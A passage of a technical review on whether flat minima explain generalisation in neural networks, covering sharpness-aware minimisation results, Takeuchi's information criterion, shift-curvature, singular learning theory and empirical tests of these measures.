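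### Flattest solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the one-sided claim that the flattest minima generalise, which the rescaling objection does not refute. The inputs were lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained small ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples with d = 30, using squared error and SAM with a batch size of 1. They measured sharpness as Tr H.

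| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Bias terms are constants added to the input of each hidden unit. Wen and colleagues prove that in networks without bias terms, the test loss of any flattest solution is at most of order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. In networks with bias terms, some of the flattest solutions only memorise the training data.

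At a zero-loss minimum, Tr H is the average of |∇f|² over the training examples. An active hidden unit with output s and outgoing weight v contributes s² + v²(d + 1) ≥ 2|vs|√(d + 1) to |∇f|². On each example, the products vs must add up to the label, so Tr H is at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30.

One way to reach this minimum is to give each training example its own unit, with a bias that switches the unit off for every other input. With 100 examples, this network is wrong on every input outside the training set, which is nearly all of the 2³⁰ possible inputs. Another way is to use four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, which makes the network correct on every input. Both networks have a trace of 11.1, so Tr H doesn't show which one generalises. Without a bias, a unit is active on up to half of all inputs and can rarely be active on only one of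 100 examples, which rules out the memorising solution.

In the network with layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden activations of each example, some of the flattest solutions also fail to generalise, but SAM still finds one that does. Minimising Tr H can't explain why SAM finds that one rather than one that fails. Wen and colleagues conclude that some other property of the training process must contribute, but don't identify it.

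These results show that a general theorem deriving good generalisation from low Tr H needs conditions on the architecture and the data. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the results don't establish how often flat memorising solutions occur in practice.

### Training without gradient noise

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li, Malladi and Arora, training on the full dataset at every step generalised worse than SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) closed this gap with careful tuning in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, which suggests that gradient noise is not essential for good generalisation. Their ResNet-18, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step, reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline.

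That run still had some randomness because it used random changes to the images. A version without random sampling or random image changes also exceeded 95%. Both needed more training steps than usual, strict limits on gradient size, and explicit regularisation.

Geiping and colleagues based their regularisation on the implicit penalty that SGD places on squared batch gradients, which Smith and colleagues derived. At a minimum of the loss, this penalty is proportional to Tr C. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the noise but added back an estimate of its average effect. Ordinary full-batch training gave sharp solutions that generalised poorly, and the modified version reached flatter ones. The experiment shows that random batches are unnecessary for good generalisation, but flatness may still be useful.

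Adding noise can still lead training to flatter minima. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) added noise to large-batch training, with a separate variance for each weight taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information. This consistently lowered the largest eigenvalue of H, measured in a way that accounts for rescaling, and in some cases brought it down to the small-batch level. Zhu and colleagues had found that similar noise did not help the network leave a sharp minimum, but they added it only after the network had reached that minimum.

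Gradient descent might also find flat minima easily without any noise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the claim that flat minima generalise from what it calls the volume hypothesis, which is that gradient descent tends to find minima that occupy a large volume of parameter space. A larger region is easier to reach, whatever the covariance of the gradient noise.

### Recent results and language models

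Studies from 2025 and 2026 treat flatness as one factor among several, and how well it predicts generalisation depends on the task, the architecture and the training method. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams show in synthetic classification problems that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness even when the network generalises perfectly. They reject flatness as a universal sign of good generalisation because some problems may require a sharper function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* argues that the usual explanation based on flatness leaves out the amount of training data, although deep learning works well only with a lot of it. It also argues that flat minima may not generalise when data are scarce.

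*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, while the position paper *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) returns to the PAC-Bayes idea that flatness matters only relative to the size of the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2017 that sharpness and weight size together explained differences that sharpness alone did not, but Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference when they dropped weight size from their sharpness bound. The 2026 study therefore examines sharpness and weight size side by side, without combining them in a fixed formula.

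For language models, there is little direct evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in their random seeds. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative.

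Researchers are nonetheless applying flatness methods to larger language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) develops one for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. It notes that there is little research on how sharpness relates to generalisation in LoRA. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM in reinforcement learning, where a language model receives rewards for answers that a program can check. It claims to be the first to use SAM in this late stage of training, and reports that SAM reduces the loss of variety in answers that such training tends to cause. This result supports the method but provides little evidence on whether flatness produces the benefit.

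## Predicting the generalisation gap from both matrices

Sharpness measures use H but not C, and they predict the generalisation gap unreliably. A classical formula that the statistician Kei Takeuchi published in 1976 uses both matrices and estimates the size of the gap, whereas a sharpness measure can only rank networks.

### From a shifted minimum to a gap

Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest average loss over unlimited data, and let H and C be the Hessian and gradient covariance at θ°, also over unlimited data. Training on N examples finds a slightly different point, θ̂. We can derive the generalisation gap in five steps.

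1. At θ°, the average gradient over unlimited data is zero. Over the N training examples it is a random vector g with covariance C/N.

2. At θ̂, the training gradient is zero. If the loss is nearly quadratic, g + H(θ̂ − θ°) ≈ 0, so sampling has shifted the minimum by −H⁻¹g. This shift has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N.

3. A shift δ raises the test loss by ½δᵀHδ. Averaged over training sets, the rise is ½Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

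4. The training loss has nearly the same curvature, but its lowest point is θ̂. On average, it is lower at θ̂ than at θ° by the same ½Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

5. The choice of θ° doesn't depend on the training set, so the training and test losses at θ° agree on average. Adding the two halves gives

expected gap = Tr(H⁻¹C)/N

The Takeuchi information criterion is the training loss plus this term, though papers on neural networks often use the name for the term alone. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two parts but leaves out the division by N in its main formula. This changes the predicted size of the gap but not the ranking of networks trained on the same number of examples.

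For example, suppose a model estimates the mean of data with variance 4 from 100 points. Then H = 1 and C = 4, and the predicted gap is 0.04. Half of it comes from the error in the estimated mean, and half from the sample mean fitting its own sample better than the true mean does.

### What happens to flatness

In the eigenbasis of H, the formula becomes

expected gap = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ/λᵢ

where cᵢ is the gradient variance along the eigenvector with curvature λᵢ. Curvature is in the denominator. If two directions have the same gradient variance but curvatures of 100 and 1, the flatter one contributes 100 times as much to the gap. Sampling shifts the minimum 100 times as far along it, which outweighs its lower curvature. The sketch by Keskar and colleagues, in which a sharper minimum has a larger gap, holds the shift fixed.

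If C = H, the curvatures cancel and every direction contributes 1/N to the gap. With 500 directions and 50,000 training examples, the gap is 0.01, whether the curvatures are all 1 or all 100. This special case is Akaike's information criterion, which predicts a gap equal to the number of parameters divided by N. If C = αH, the curvatures still cancel and the gap is αk/N, where k is the number of directions with non-zero curvature. With α = 0.25, the same network would have a gap of 0.0025.

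Xie and colleagues assume C = H to derive SGD's strong preference for flat minima, but under that assumption the classical formula predicts no advantage for flat minima on new data, which is awkward for the flat-minima account.

Flatness can matter again if C and H are not proportional. Zhang, Yang and Tu found that noise along the steep directions of cross-entropy networks grows as the curvature to a power of up to about 1.4. At that power, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another contributes about six times as much to the gap, so lowering the largest curvatures would reduce the gap. In the diffusion model of Ding and colleagues, where the power within a layer was below 1, the flatter directions would contribute more.

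Flatness can also reduce the effective number of directions. Weight decay of strength γ adds γ to every curvature of the training loss, and the formula becomes Tr((H + γI)⁻¹C)/N. With C = H, a direction of curvature λ then contributes λ/(λ + γ) to the trace. If γ = 0.01, 500 directions contribute a total of about 495 when each has curvature 1, and 250 when each has curvature 0.01. Making the minimum 100 times flatter therefore only halves the gap.

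### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues tested the Takeuchi criterion on networks small enough for them to compute both matrices. They first trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 reduced images of house numbers, varying the width from 8 to 100 units. They then fixed the width at 70 and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones. In both experiments the Takeuchi criterion matched the measured gap more closely than Akaike's criterion or the sensitivity of the loss to changes in the input.

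Akaike's criterion had little chance of succeeding in the second experiment because it depends only on the number of parameters and examples. It predicts a gap of about 2.1 for the 70-unit network regardless of how many labels are random.

The second test used the varied set of networks from their matrix comparisons. The criterion tracked the gap closely across all of them, while Tr H was only weakly related to it. Replacing H with F made almost no difference.

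Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test images, because the formula is defined over the full data distribution. They also computed Tr H on test images, so the comparison between the two measures is fair. But the criterion can't replace a held-out test set if computing it requires one.

Held-out data may also make the criterion look better than it is. When a network has memorised its training set, the gap is almost equal to the test loss. Confident mistakes on test images raise both the test loss and the C measured on those images, so C and the gap would rise together even if the shift in the minimum had little to do with the gap. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* makes a related point about Tr C/Tr F, a version of the criterion that takes less computation. With few classes, the many small eigenvalues dominate both traces, and in logistic regression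 with several classes those eigenvalues grow with the error rate.

Using training images instead would cause the opposite problem. In the one-logit model, C is 1/99 of H when the model gives every training label a probability of 0.99. If the same ratio held in a network with 500 directions and 50,000 examples, the predicted gap would be 0.0001, however badly the network did on new images.

The number of directions also depends partly on the choice of cut-off, because dividing by the many near-zero eigenvalues of H makes the estimate unstable. Thomas and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest, and report that smaller cut-offs sometimes gave very noisy estimates and larger ones severe underestimates. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a cut-off of 1/1,000 keeps 1,000 directions and a cut-off of 1/100 keeps 100. If C is also proportional to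 H, the predicted gap is ten times larger with the smaller cut-off.

The ratio Tr C/Tr F avoids the inversion. It worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones. If C = αF, the full criterion is αk/N but the ratio of traces is just α, so the ratio leaves out the number of directions. (Thomas and colleagues give the ratio as α times the number of parameters, but the dimension cancels.)

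### Curvature along the shift

Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, defend the role of curvature by expanding the test loss around its own minimum. Let s be the vector from the training minimum to the nearest minimum of the test loss, and let H_test be the Hessian of the test loss there. Then

test loss at the training minimum ≈ test loss at the test minimum + ½sᵀH_test s

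They call the last term the shift-curvature. SGD noise adds two more terms, one from the spread of the parameters around the training minimum and one from a small offset in their average position. Both are proportional to η/B, so the shift-curvature may matter most when the noise is weak.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the shift-curvature, which answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues. If a change of units makes a parameter ten times smaller, its shift s becomes ten times smaller and its curvature h becomes 100 times larger, so the product s²h stays the same.

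With a very large test set, s is the random shift from the Takeuchi derivation with its sign reversed. The shift-curvature then averages ½Tr(H⁻¹C)/N, the half of the gap that comes from the rise in test loss. Bradley and colleagues treat s as fixed and argue that lower curvature in every direction is beneficial, because the direction of s is unknown during training. In the Takeuchi derivation, however, the shift gets longer as the curvature falls, and if C = H this exactly cancels the benefit of lower curvature.

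They trained VGG16 and ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with a range of η/B. From each solution they continued training with very little noise, once on the training images and once on the test images, to find the two minima. As η/B increased, the curvature along the line between the minima fell. The distance between them grew for VGG16 and shrank for ResNet-10, but the shift-curvature fell in both networks. If C had equalled H and the number of directions had stayed the same, the shift-curvature would not have changed on average, so flatter solutions seem to have had an advantage here.

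Bradley and colleagues found that the shift-curvature contributed more to the test loss than the loss at the test minimum did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A network as large as VGG16 can probably memorise the 10,000 test images. Training on them would then bring the loss at the test minimum close to zero, so the shift-curvature would have to account for most of the test loss, whatever caused that loss.

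### When the minimum isn't isolated

The Takeuchi derivation inverts H, so it needs a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, calls a model that meets this condition regular and any other model singular. Networks with hidden layers are generally singular.

Discarding the flat directions sometimes solves the problem. In the network with output abx and target x, moving along the curve of minima, ab = 1, doesn't change the output, so the noise and the curvature are both zero in that direction. The formula can then be applied to the remaining direction. If the target is 0 instead, the loss is ½a²b² and the minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. At the origin, where the lines cross, H is zero, so it has no nonzero eigenvalue to invert, and a quadratic approximation can't describe the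 loss there.

Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient (also called the real log canonical threshold), which exists in both cases. As ε goes to zero, the volume of parameter space in which the average loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly as ε raised to this coefficient. For a regular model with d parameters, the coefficient is d/2. For both versions of the two-weight network it is ½, so the two weights count as one parameter. Making the whole valley flatter enlarges the volume but doesn't change the coefficient.

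Watanabe shows that, with N examples, the average test loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the learning coefficient divided by N. The generalisation gap is 2ν/N, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular model, ν is ½Tr(H⁻¹C), which gives Takeuchi's formula. If the model can also reproduce the true distribution, ν is d/2, which gives Akaike's formula. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) notes that the learning coefficient and ν are equal in this last case but generally differ in singular models.

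To estimate the gap without knowing ν, one can draw many parameter settings from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data, and compute the variance of each training example's log-likelihood across these settings. The average of these variances estimates the gap, and adding it to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) proves that, as N grows, WAIC becomes equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, which retrains the model once for each example with that example left out.

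These results don't transfer directly to a network trained with SGD. They concern predictions averaged over the posterior, but SGD produces a single set of parameters. They also hold in the limit of unlimited data, and Watanabe remarks that even huge datasets are far from that limit for deep networks. Naganuma and colleagues consider posterior sampling too computationally demanding for large networks.

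### Tests on larger networks

Naganuma and colleagues tested Takeuchi's criterion on more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures, the largest a VGG-16 with about 134 million parameters. They argue that the criterion is valid in the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that their weights change very little in training and the output stays almost linear in the weights.

Naganuma and colleagues wrongly claim that F is invertible in this regime. They reason that it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel matrix, but the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues. With ten classes, F computed on N examples has at most 10N non-zero eigenvalues. The VGG-16 has about 3,358 parameters per example, so at least 99.7% of the eigenvalues of F on the training data are zero. The linear regime does ensure that training from a given starting point reaches one particular solution.

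The exact matrices would need about 200 terabytes of memory even for a ResNet-8, so for the larger networks Naganuma and colleagues used only the diagonals, or the ratio Tr C/Tr F. The table gives Kendall's τ between this ratio and the gap in loss, among networks that differ in settings such as the learning rate and momentum. Skip connections let a signal bypass a layer.

| Network and data | Parameters per example | τ |
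|---|---|---|
| Three layers, reduced MNIST | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections, reduced MNIST | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 269 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |

The traces of H, F and C did not predict the gap on their own. The full Tr(F⁻¹C) had a τ of −0.43 for the networks in the first row, so the approximation didn't cause the failure there. The failure also doesn't fit the classical theory, which should work best when examples greatly outnumber parameters. Naganuma and colleagues attribute it to distance from the linear regime. But they judge that distance mainly by the number of parameters per example, and τ doesn't rise steadily with that number among the larger networks.

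They also estimated the criterion from held-out images, so the larger networks' success may partly reflect mistakes on those images. None of the networks used batch normalisation or data augmentation.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, computed the criterion without test images and got a much worse result. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared networks that differed in one setting at a time. The average τ with the accuracy gap was −0.01 for the diagonal version of the criterion, 0.03 for Tr H and 0.19 for a form of adaptive sharpness.

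The average is near zero, but different settings gave opposite results. The criterion's τ was 0.32 when only the learning rate varied and −0.23 when only weight decay varied. Tr H behaved almost identically. Weight decay probably stops the network from becoming extremely confident, which leaves larger gradients and curvatures on the training data even as the generalisation gap shrinks.

The two studies differ in several ways, so the reason for their disagreement is unclear. Takeuchi's formula predicts a gap in loss, but Nakai and colleagues measured a gap in accuracy, which can shrink while the loss gap grows. Leaving out test images also matters in principle. Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Gastpar and colleagues that, for networks with more parameters than data, no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and data distribution.
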